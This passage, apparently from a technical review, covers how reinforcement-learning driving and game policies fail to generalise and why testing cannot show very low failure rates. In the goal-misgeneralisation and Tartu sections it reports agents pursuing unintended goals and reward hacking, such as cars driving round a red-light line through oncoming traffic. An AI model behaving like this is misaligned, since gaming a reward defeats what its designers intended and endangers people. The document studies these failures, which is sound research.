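A policy can also fail in new situations drawn from the same distribution as its training situations. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find and feed the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map and go straight to the right enclosure, or it can look through the windows of one enclosure after another, which works 95% of the time. If it trains in only a few zoos, the robot can learn to read all of their maps perfectly, so using the map is the best strategy in every training zoo. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't teach it to do this, because looking was never the best strategy in training.

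Ghosh and colleagues describe the problem as an *epistemic POMDP*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything relevant about the state. For example, a robot's camera may capture a whole map, but the robot's limited training is consistent with many ways of reading maps. In effect, the robot cannot determine which of many possible environments it is in. "Epistemic" refers to this lack of knowledge.

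The formal version starts with a prior probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities on the training data. Each episode takes place in a single environment, drawn at random according to the updated probabilities, and the agent is not told which one. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this problem, the epistemic POMDP, equals its expected return in new situations. The policy that is best for the epistemic POMDP therefore also generalises best, and it usually has to adapt during an episode as the agent finds out more about which environment it is in.

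Ghosh and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, DQN, on a task in which the agent saw a picture of an item of clothing and had to name its category. A correct guess ended the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent lost one point and had to guess again from the same picture. When the trained policy got a new picture wrong, it gave the same wrong answer at every later step. Two simple variants did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order of confidence.

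The algorithm treats the picture as the complete state, so the same picture always leads to the same choice. Suppose that, based on the training evidence, a new picture is 90% likely to be a shirt and 10% likely to be a coat, and the agent guesses until it is right. A policy that always answers "shirt" never finishes in 10% of such cases. A policy that remembers its guesses can try "shirt" and then "coat", which averages only 0.1 wrong guesses. The best policy without a memory chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the likelihoods. It answers "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, and averages 0.6 wrong guesses. The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent should be, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness without regard to this can fail badly.

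Calculating the best policy exactly is impractical, so an algorithm called LEEP approximates it. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each one for differing too much from the combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. An action therefore remains possible as long as one of the four policies gives it a high probability.

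The tests used Procgen, a set of video games in which a program generates each level. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game, then played levels from the full range. LEEP scored higher than PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on new levels of three games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same on a fourth, BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so using several networks accounted for only part of the improvement.

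These experiments measured average scores in games, not the frequency of rare disasters. An agent can correct a wrong guess only if it survives, and a car that misjudges a level crossing may be destroyed. The ideal policy for the epistemic POMDP would account for this risk, for example by slowing down when unsure, but LEEP's four policies only crudely approximate the range of environments a car might be in. LEEP's way of combining them is also poorly suited to dangerous work. It keeps any action that at least one policy recommends, which makes sense in a maze, but a car should perhaps avoid any action that at least one policy rates as unsafe.

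A policy with this kind of ambiguity may keep repeating an action that is visibly not working, such as trying to turn into a closed road. Another sign is that several policies with equally good training records disagree about what to do. Agreement is weaker evidence that the ambiguity is absent, because networks of the same design may all make the same wrong guess.

### Too few distinctions or too many

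Extra training does not help if the network cannot represent the distinction that matters. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained graph neural networks, which process objects and their relations, on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. The policies solved all or nearly all of the tests in six of the ten types of problem.

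One of the failures was in Logistics, where trucks and planes carry packages between cities. With one of the two training algorithms, the policy solved only 36% of the tests, even when it always took its preferred action and avoided states it had already visited. This type of network cannot determine whether the vehicle carrying a package is already in the package's destination city, because that requires keeping track of three objects at once. When Ståhlberg and colleagues supplied this information as an extra input, the success rate rose to 91%. It reached 100% when they also trained the policy to reach the goal without repeating states, instead of training it to find the shortest plan. No compact rule finds the shortest plan in every Logistics problem, so the original objective had made it harder for the policy to generalise.

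The policies failed for a different reason in Spanner, where an agent must pick up spanners along a corridor and then use them to tighten nuts at the far end. They solved 68% to 82% of the tests and failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training. The network could represent a solution, and a version of the algorithm that calculated the policy's values exactly in a table solved every test. Ståhlberg and colleagues concluded that the ordinary algorithms had not sampled enough dead ends, the states from which the agent can no longer succeed. The policies needed more experience of failure in Spanner but a better representation in Logistics, and success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

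A policy can also fail because it makes too many distinctions. Mustakim and Lehnert study agents that sort histories into groups, called abstract states, and treat all histories in a group as equivalent. With too many groups, a new history often falls into one for which the agent has no data, while having too few puts histories that require different actions together.

Mustakim and Lehnert demonstrate this with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". The agent moves around an endless grid and learns after each move only whether it has come closer to the goal. They calculated policies for starting points within three steps of the goal and tested them from 50 steps away. A policy that used only the last one or two steps did much worse than one that used the last four, because it had too little information to determine the goal's direction. Policies that used more than four steps also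 did worse, because the exact sequence of recent moves had often never come up in training, and the policy then moved at random.

This suggests that a driving policy would generalise better if it ignored details that don't affect the right action, such as the colour of the car in front. However, Mustakim and Lehnert chose the groupings by hand and calculated the policies directly, without trial and error. They leave open how an agent could learn a good grouping for itself. Ignoring details also carries a risk in traffic, where a small detail can change the right action.

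### Goal misgeneralisation

In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still skilfully passed the obstacles to reach the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

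Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent wants anything. The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin. But "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour on every training level, so both earned the same reward, and "go right" was apparently easier for the network to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this kind of overlap *goal-environment ambiguity*.

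Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the mistake much less common, and larger shares reduced it further. This is encouraging if engineers know which two goals the agent might confuse. But 2% is 20,000 times the one-in-a-million frequency in Liu and Feng's example, and someone first has to realise that the coin's position needs to vary. CoinRun's variety did not help, because the program that generated the levels changed the obstacles and enemies but always put the coin in the same place.

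Training conditions also have to vary enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a small area near the corner during training, the agents still relied on location until the area was quite large. In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line, so nothing determined whether colour or shape mattered. When tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

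A different training objective may help. Most methods maximise average return, and if the coin is out of place in only one level in 10,000, always going right barely lowers that average. A method that minimises worst-case regret instead focuses on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible behaviour, so even one such level can matter a great deal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when a policy approximately maximises average return, but not when it minimises worst-case expected regret. In grid-world experiments, training on randomly varied levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more resistant, though they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret. Researchers still can't reliably predict which goal an agent will pursue outside training, according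 to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Wrong goals and plain incompetence

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) compares the two kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing useful. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles well but followed the new partner from one wrong sphere to the next. It carried on even though it lost points each time and could observe the losses. Its score was well below zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

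Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with a wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent agent, which causes accidents, because it can use its skill to reach states the incompetent one never would. The difference grows with the agent's abilities and freedom. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents learned to chop down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping as fast as possible did no harm. Once it became skilful, it usually felled every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it wiped them out permanently.

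In a fast physical system, an agent's incompetence can be about as dangerous as a wrong goal. In an aircraft close to the ground, or a car at motorway speed, a few seconds of incompetence can kill everyone on board. Wrong goals are the greater danger when serious harm takes a long series of skilful actions, or when doing nothing is safe. For example, a warehouse robot that freezes is a nuisance, but one that competently delivers chemicals to the wrong room could be a serious hazard.

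Failures caused by a wrong goal are also harder to notice. An incompetent policy tends to swerve, stall or hesitate, which an observer or a simple monitor may notice. A policy with the wrong goal can look normal until that goal and the intended one require different actions. The agent's own estimates may not reveal the problem either. The CoinRun agent had a second network that predicted the remaining reward, and its predictions were high at the end of a level whether or not the coin was there. To expose such a fault, a tester has to separate things that always appeared together in training, such as the coin and the right-hand wall.

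## The view that more varied training closes the gap

If policies fail because their training left things out, an obvious remedy is to make the training more varied. A crash in a simulator harms no one, so an agent can face far more danger there than any human driver does in a lifetime. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, make this case for a driving simulator built by the company Applied Intuition. They point out that most recorded driving consists of lane following, gentle curves and routine stops, which teach an agent the least. Aggressive cut-ins and near misses with pedestrians are rare in the records, and driving more miles adds them only slowly, but a simulator can produce them on demand.

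Simulation can also produce rare events cheaply. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator developed at Apple. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. That is more than 1,300 times the distance covered by someone who drives 20,000 km a year for 60 years. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000. It contained about a trillion steps, so an event that takes up one step in a billion would have come up about a thousand times, provided the simulator could generate it.

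### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings at random between episodes. Let ξ be the settings, p(ξ) the distribution they are drawn from, and J(π, ξ) the expected return of policy π under those settings. The goal of training is to find the policy that maximises E[J(π, ξ)], the average of J over settings drawn from p(ξ). Proponents hope that if the range of settings is wide enough, a real road will be just one more variation.

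Gigaflow starts each episode on one of 128 variants of eight artificial maps, which are stretched, skewed and flipped. Flipping also turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. It places between 1 and 150 road users at random and gives each a random size, destination, and response to throttle and steering. Traffic lights get random timings, and in a fifth of episodes none of them work. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.

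Gigaflow randomises the rewards too. Each road user gets its own penalties for colliding, leaving the road, running red lights and accelerating uncomfortably. The network receives the penalties of the car it is controlling, but not those of the cars around it. Cars with a low collision penalty learn to drive aggressively, and the other cars have to respond without any input showing which cars those are. After training, engineers can set the penalties to cautious values to make the same network drive carefully.

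Even small variations in training can matter a great deal. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave each simulated car hidden errors of up to 10% in its steering and acceleration. Policies trained without these errors made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics, because they steered too much or too little.

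Randomisation covers only what somebody decided to vary, as with the CoinRun levels. Wu and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for lacking construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles, cars parked at the kerb and jaywalking pedestrians. Their own simulator adds all of these, but it is still limited to the situations they thought to include.

### Self-play

A driving agent needs other road users to practise with. Recorded drivers repeat the same paths whatever the agent does, and cars that follow hand-written rules are predictable. In self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, the agent practises with copies of itself.

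In Gigaflow, a single network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian. At each step, it chooses an action for each road user based on that road user's own observations, and the simulator moves them all. Each road user then receives its own reward, and the learning algorithm updates the shared network using everyone's experience. The updated network then controls all the traffic, and the cycle repeats. The traffic is chaotic at first but becomes competent and dense, with merges and tight manoeuvres that nobody scripted, so the difficulty rises with the agent's skill.

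In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a policy can't come to depend on its opponent's help. Driving requires coordination, and copies of one network may learn behaviour that works only with each other. *SPACeR* (2025), which describes a self-play method that rewards human-like driving, lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

### Weighting training towards critical events

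Most steps are uneventful, even in dense traffic. Gigaflow finds the eventful ones with a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from each state. The *advantage* of an action is roughly the return that followed it minus the return the critic predicted. On an empty straight road, the prediction is nearly right, so the advantage is close to zero. The advantage is large and positive for a swerve that narrowly avoids a collision, and large and negative for one that causes a collision.

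Gigaflow discards every sample whose absolute advantage is less than 1% of a running average of the largest values. This removes about 80% of samples and raises training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. In a comparison using about 30% of the full computing budget, a version without the filter levelled off at a clearly lower score on one CARLA benchmark, and its agents failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time. Wu and colleagues use a softer version, which selects stretches of driving more often when their total advantage is larger and gives frequently selected stretches less weight to limit the resulting bias.

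Discarding 80% of the samples increases the share of any rare event in the remaining data at most fivefold. The filter therefore removes much of the noise from routine driving that Liu and Feng describe, but most of the extra experience of emergencies must come from the length of training.

### Gigaflow's results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one Gigaflow policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them, and it beat the best specialised system on each. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic in four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against a previous best of 92.2. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers watched all 15 and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. Wu and colleagues have since reached 94.19 on the same benchmark.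 These scores reward progress and comfort as well as safety, and replaying the human driver's recorded route scores only 82.

In the best-known result, Gigaflow agents drove on average 3 million km, or 17.5 years without a break, between incidents, which is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ incidents per hour. An incident was any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, the researchers cite an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, though many minor collisions are never reported.

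That test's conditions were favourable. All 50 cars in each simulated world ran the same policy with cautious settings. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, restored ordinary traffic lights and made each car treat itself as slightly larger than it was. The figure therefore describes how well the policy drives under cautious settings when every other car is running it too.

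The policy performed much worse among other kinds of traffic. In Waymax, a benchmark built on recordings from the driverless-car company Waymo, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios of eight seconds each. The researchers judged that it was at fault in five and could have avoided them. That is about one every 20 hours over 98 hours of driving, nearly 8,000 times the rate in the self-play test. The scenarios are harder than average driving, and perception errors or odd behaviour by the rule-driven cars contributed to some of the five. Still, the size of the difference shows how much a failure rate can depend on the other traffic.

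### More scenes, fewer collisions

If more varied training closes the gap, failures should become rarer as the number of different training scenes grows. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. Each scene supplied a road layout, starting positions and destinations for nine seconds of driving, without pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and lost 0.75 each time they collided or left the road.

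With 10,000 or more training scenes, the agents did about as well on new scenes as on familiar ones, but they still crashed about once every half hour. In 10,000 unseen scenes, on average 0.44% of the agents in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road. The collision rate in the training scenes was 0.38%, so almost all of the remaining failures were of a kind that also occurred in training.

The agents still struggled with unusual tasks. The researchers took 13 scenes in which the agents always succeeded and moved the destinations behind the cars. Success fell to 53.5%, and 10% of the agents collided. Fewer than 2% of agents in the training data had to reverse or make a U-turn, and most of those that reversed were leaving a parking space. Fifteen minutes of extra training on the 13 scenes brought success back to 100%. This is good evidence that a policy can quickly learn to handle a situation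 once engineers have identified it. It does not show how the policy would do on other scenes with destinations behind the car, because the researchers tested it on the 13 it had practised.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They ranked 10,000 unseen scenes by how often the test car's recorded path crossed the paths of other road users, and kept the top 200. Each policy drove each scene ten times among cars that followed simple rules for keeping their distance. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision. "Maps" are again nine-second scenes.

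| Training maps | At fault, no human data | All collisions, no human data | At fault, 30 minutes of human data | All collisions, 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8 | 46.6 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| 100 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 16.8 | 22.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

In training without human data, increasing the number of maps from 10 to 1,000 cut at-fault collisions by a factor of seven. Increasing it further to 50,000 cut the remaining collisions by only a third.

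The rise from 3.2% to 3.8% at the end is probably due to chance. The paper gives both figures an error of ±0.4 percentage points, which matches the standard error for 2,000 independent runs. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, as large as the difference. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 2,000 runs are repeats of only 200 scenes. If all ten runs of a scene ended the same way, the standard error of each figure would be more than one point. The total collision rate kept falling, from 9.0% to 7.6%, but that change is also too small to be conclusive.

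This levelling-off does not prove that variety has stopped helping. Every policy trained for 20 billion steps, so policies with more maps spent less time on each one, about 400,000 steps per map with 50,000 maps compared with two billion with ten. Cornelisse and colleagues instead suspect that performance levels off because the scenes are short and the cars in them seldom get in each other's way. Another 40,000 such scenes add many new road layouts but little practice in difficult encounters. The researchers suggest choosing scenes by average advantage, making some cars blind to others, and training against people who do not react.

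### What human data changed

The human data in the table came from 200 recordings of an expert driver, nine seconds each. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a network τ to imitate this driver, then froze it and trained the self-play policy π to minimise

L = L_PPO + λ E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)].

L_PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, written as a loss. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when π gives a low probability to actions that τ would often take. E is the average over situations the policy itself reaches. λ, set to 0.075, determines how strongly training pulls the policy towards the human style.

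In a broader test on 10,000 scenes, with other road users replaying their recorded movements, adding 30 minutes of human data to self-play cut the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7%. Imitating the same data without self-play gave a rate of 12.5%. The collisions that remained when self-play and human data were combined were also milder. In a slightly different comparison, at-fault collisions fell from 213 to 62, and the share with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, or from about 50 serious collisions to about one.

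Half an hour of ordinary driving is unlikely to include many emergencies, so the policy probably did not learn how to handle them from this data. It learned to leave more room and drive more slowly, with the average drive lasting 64 steps instead of 38. But it also left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%, and the proportion of drives completed without any failure stayed at about 97%.

### A replication attempt in Tartu

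Sisask and colleagues want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They followed Gigaflow's general approach, using an open-source simulator and a map of the city with 436 km of lanes, and trained two networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. They were not trying to match Gigaflow's benchmark scores. On one set of CARLA routes, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93. In Waymax, their better policy collided in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

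Some of the failures came from the reward. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points for crossing it. The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA penalises and their simulator did not. In the other 16%, the car drove round the end of the line through the oncoming lane. This is *reward hacking*, where a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but here the reward itself made the dangerous manoeuvre worthwhile, so training on more junctions of the same kind would only have given the policy more practice at it.

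The policy also ignored stop signs unless another vehicle was coming. The researchers had set no penalty for this because their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. Of 117 violations, 62% involved no vehicle that the car had to respond to, 24% involved the car stopping for other traffic but in the wrong place, and 14% were dangerous.

The policy's reliance on other drivers is harder to notice. In 63 staged encounters, one copy of the policy drove on a main road while another approached from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. The cars had learned to negotiate with each other and were apparently not using the rule that the car at the stop line yields. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.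 In the CARLA simulator, the policy caused collisions by failing to yield at four-way stops. It also sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car head-on, with neither giving way.

People who favour scaling can fairly object that this was a small experiment. The two networks trained on 57 and 630 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. In one Gigaflow test, cars had to merge from several blocked motorway lanes into one, which they did only sometimes after ten billion training steps but reliably after a hundred billion. Other skills took up to a trillion. Sisask and colleagues also suggest longer training and larger networks as one way forward. Yet their network with 57 years of experience collided half as often in Waymax as the one with 630, so the network's design mattered more there than the amount of practice. Larger networks also made little difference in preliminary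 trials.

Better reward design is also part of the reply. A further penalty for driving through a junction on red would remove the benefit of going around the line. Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations with what seems to be a similar reward, and Sisask and colleagues can't explain why. Its designers did take some precautions, such as limiting simulated red lights to ten seconds so that an agent would never lose more reward by waiting than by crossing. Some rules are difficult to turn into a reward. For example, Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car yielded properly. They suggest using human data for such cases.

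Reward design and human data may well fix each of these faults, but someone has to notice a fault first. The researchers found these by watching recordings of frequent failures.

### What the simulator leaves out

Gigaflow gives its agents the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, with little noise. *Pictura* (2026), which describes a newer simulator, notes that hardly any on-board sensors can supply this information. A real car must infer it from camera images and other signals, and may miss a pedestrian. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that act on images, but fast simulators get their speed by drawing very simple images. Pictura's simulator draws boxes and lines in perspective but leaves out visual appearance, so an agent can't learn from it how low sun or a dirty lens changes what a camera sees.

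The physics is also simple. Gigaflow detects collisions but does not simulate what happens after impact. Sisask and colleagues found that cars in their simulator took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the team added a limit on friction. Even then, the lowest friction coefficient they simulated was 0.7, typical of a dry road and far above that of ice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their work took place entirely in simulation, and that nobody can make claims about real roads until the policies have been transferred to them.

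Simulator bugs matter more as the policy improves. Once Gigaflow's agents rarely failed, even extremely rare bugs, when present, caused most of the recorded failures. Some cars "left the road" through gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. Over many rounds of training, the team found such bugs by watching videos of crashes and fixed them. This method can find bugs that cause false crashes, but it misses bugs that prevent crashes that would have happened on a real road, because there is no crash video to watch.

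## The view that testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

However well a policy is trained, somebody has to show that it is safe before it carries passengers. Since the early 1990s, a number of statisticians and software engineers have argued that running a system for a long time and counting its failures cannot show that its failure rate is as low as aircraft and cars need. They had hand-written software in mind, but their arguments depend only on how long a system has run and how often it has failed, so they apply equally to a neural network.

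### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a computer whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. If failures come at a constant rate, the mean time to failure at that limit is 10/10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for its first failure.

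Testing several copies at once divides the wait by the number of copies. Ten copies would take about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years. A proper test would take even longer, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a driving policy faster than real time, but the simulated hours are good evidence only if the simulator matches real driving.

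### Finding and fixing faults

Engineers usually repair a fault when a test reveals it, so they might hope to reach a very low failure rate through repeated repairs and predict that rate from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to less than 0.08% after six. On average, each repair cut it to about a quarter of its previous value.

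A system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so the 10⁻⁹ target allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and engineers would wait an average of 340,000 years to see that failure. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault alone would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

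In any system, a test reveals a fault only when the fault causes a failure. To bring the total failure rate below a very low target, engineers must find faults that cause failures almost as rarely as the target allows, and each of these takes a correspondingly long time to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reports the same pattern in test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

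A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't. This is a particular worry with neural networks because retraining can change a network's output in every state, whereas a programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines of code.

### Several versions at once

Another possible solution is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. Engineers could test each version for a feasible time and calculate the failure rate of the combined system.

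The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently, which is very hard to test. If two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the true joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

There is also direct evidence against independence. In an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams writing the versions never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on one in a thousand of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then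 fails on one input in 100,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in ten billion, but they actually do so on one in 100 million. Policies trained separately in one simulator are likely to have the same problem, because the same situations were rare or missing for all of them.

### What failure-free hours show

The best result a test can produce is no failures at all. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence this justifies.

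Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour, and assume that it is constant. The probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Suppose the observer begins with a flat prior, which gives every positive value of λ the same weight. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of λ after t failure-free hours is proportional to e^(−λt). The density has to integrate to 1, so it is t e^(−λt). For any given λ, the probability of surviving s further hours is e^(−λs). Averaging this over λ gives

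P(no failure in s further hours) = ∫ t e^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. When s equals t, the answer is 1/2. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 99% chance of surviving another ten hours, an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion.

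Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic, since it treats a thousand failures an hour as no less plausible than one in a thousand years. They therefore also asked what an observer would need to believe beforehand to give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing without failure. In one of their examples, the observer had to put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

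### How many miles for a car?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. They used classical statistics, which needs no prior. If a car has probability p of a fatality in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A car with a higher fatality rate has a smaller chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most p, the test must be long enough that a car with rate p would pass it only 5% of the time:

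(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. NHTSA estimated a lower rate of 0.99 for early 2026, which raises n to about 303 million miles because showing a lower fatality rate takes more miles.

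The 95% means that a car with a fatality rate above the human one would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a car which passes has a 95% chance of being as safe as a human driver. Cars safer than human drivers could also fail the test. A car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

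A test that allows for some deaths takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence, which would take the 100 cars more than 500 years. Testing is much more practical for common events. The cars could show that they match the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months of driving, and the rate of reported crashes with 1.6 million crash-free miles.

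Derek Jones, who writes on evidence-based software engineering, objected on a safety mailing list that Kalra and Paddock's assumption of 100 cars was arbitrary. He argued that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover even 8.8 billion miles in only 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked how to justify mass operation before allowing it. Driving 100,000 cars on public roads can show whether releasing them was right, but only after the public has borne the risk. He compared this with certifying a new airliner, where good accident statistics for earlier aircraft do not show whether the new type is one of the rare bad ones.

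### Adding what engineers already know

Carmakers already know something about a car's safety before road tests begin, because they have run simulations, inspected the design and fitted backup systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to take this knowledge into account. Their co-author Strigini is a proponent of the view to which they are replying.

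An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, but engineers can rarely justify such detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some target. The analyst then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

In the published case, the developers aim for a fatality rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundred times lower than the human rate p. Before road testing, they have confidence θ that they have achieved it. The worst prior that fits this statement puts all of θ exactly at ε, and all the remaining probability just above p. A car just above p would be unacceptable, but a failure-free test is less likely to expose it than a worse one. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence C that the rate is at most p is

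C = θ e^(−εn) / [θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−pn)].

Solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε).

With θ = 0.9 and C = 0.95, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.747, and n is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ = 0.1, n is 476 million miles, so the method requires more miles than theirs if the developers have little prior confidence. The two methods give the same answer when θ is just under one half.

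The conservative method is also strict after an accident. To support a claim of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet with one fatality would need 3.9 billion miles in total, even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

These calculations assume that the car stays the same. Suppose the developers drive 69 million fatality-free miles and then release a new version. If they are certain that it is no more dangerous than the old one, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need another 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, another 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original requirement because the strong prior confidence applied to the old version, and the new one is supported only by an 80% belief that it is no worse. Developers of learned policies retrain them often, so they would have to repeat this calculation many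 times.

### The prior needs evidence too

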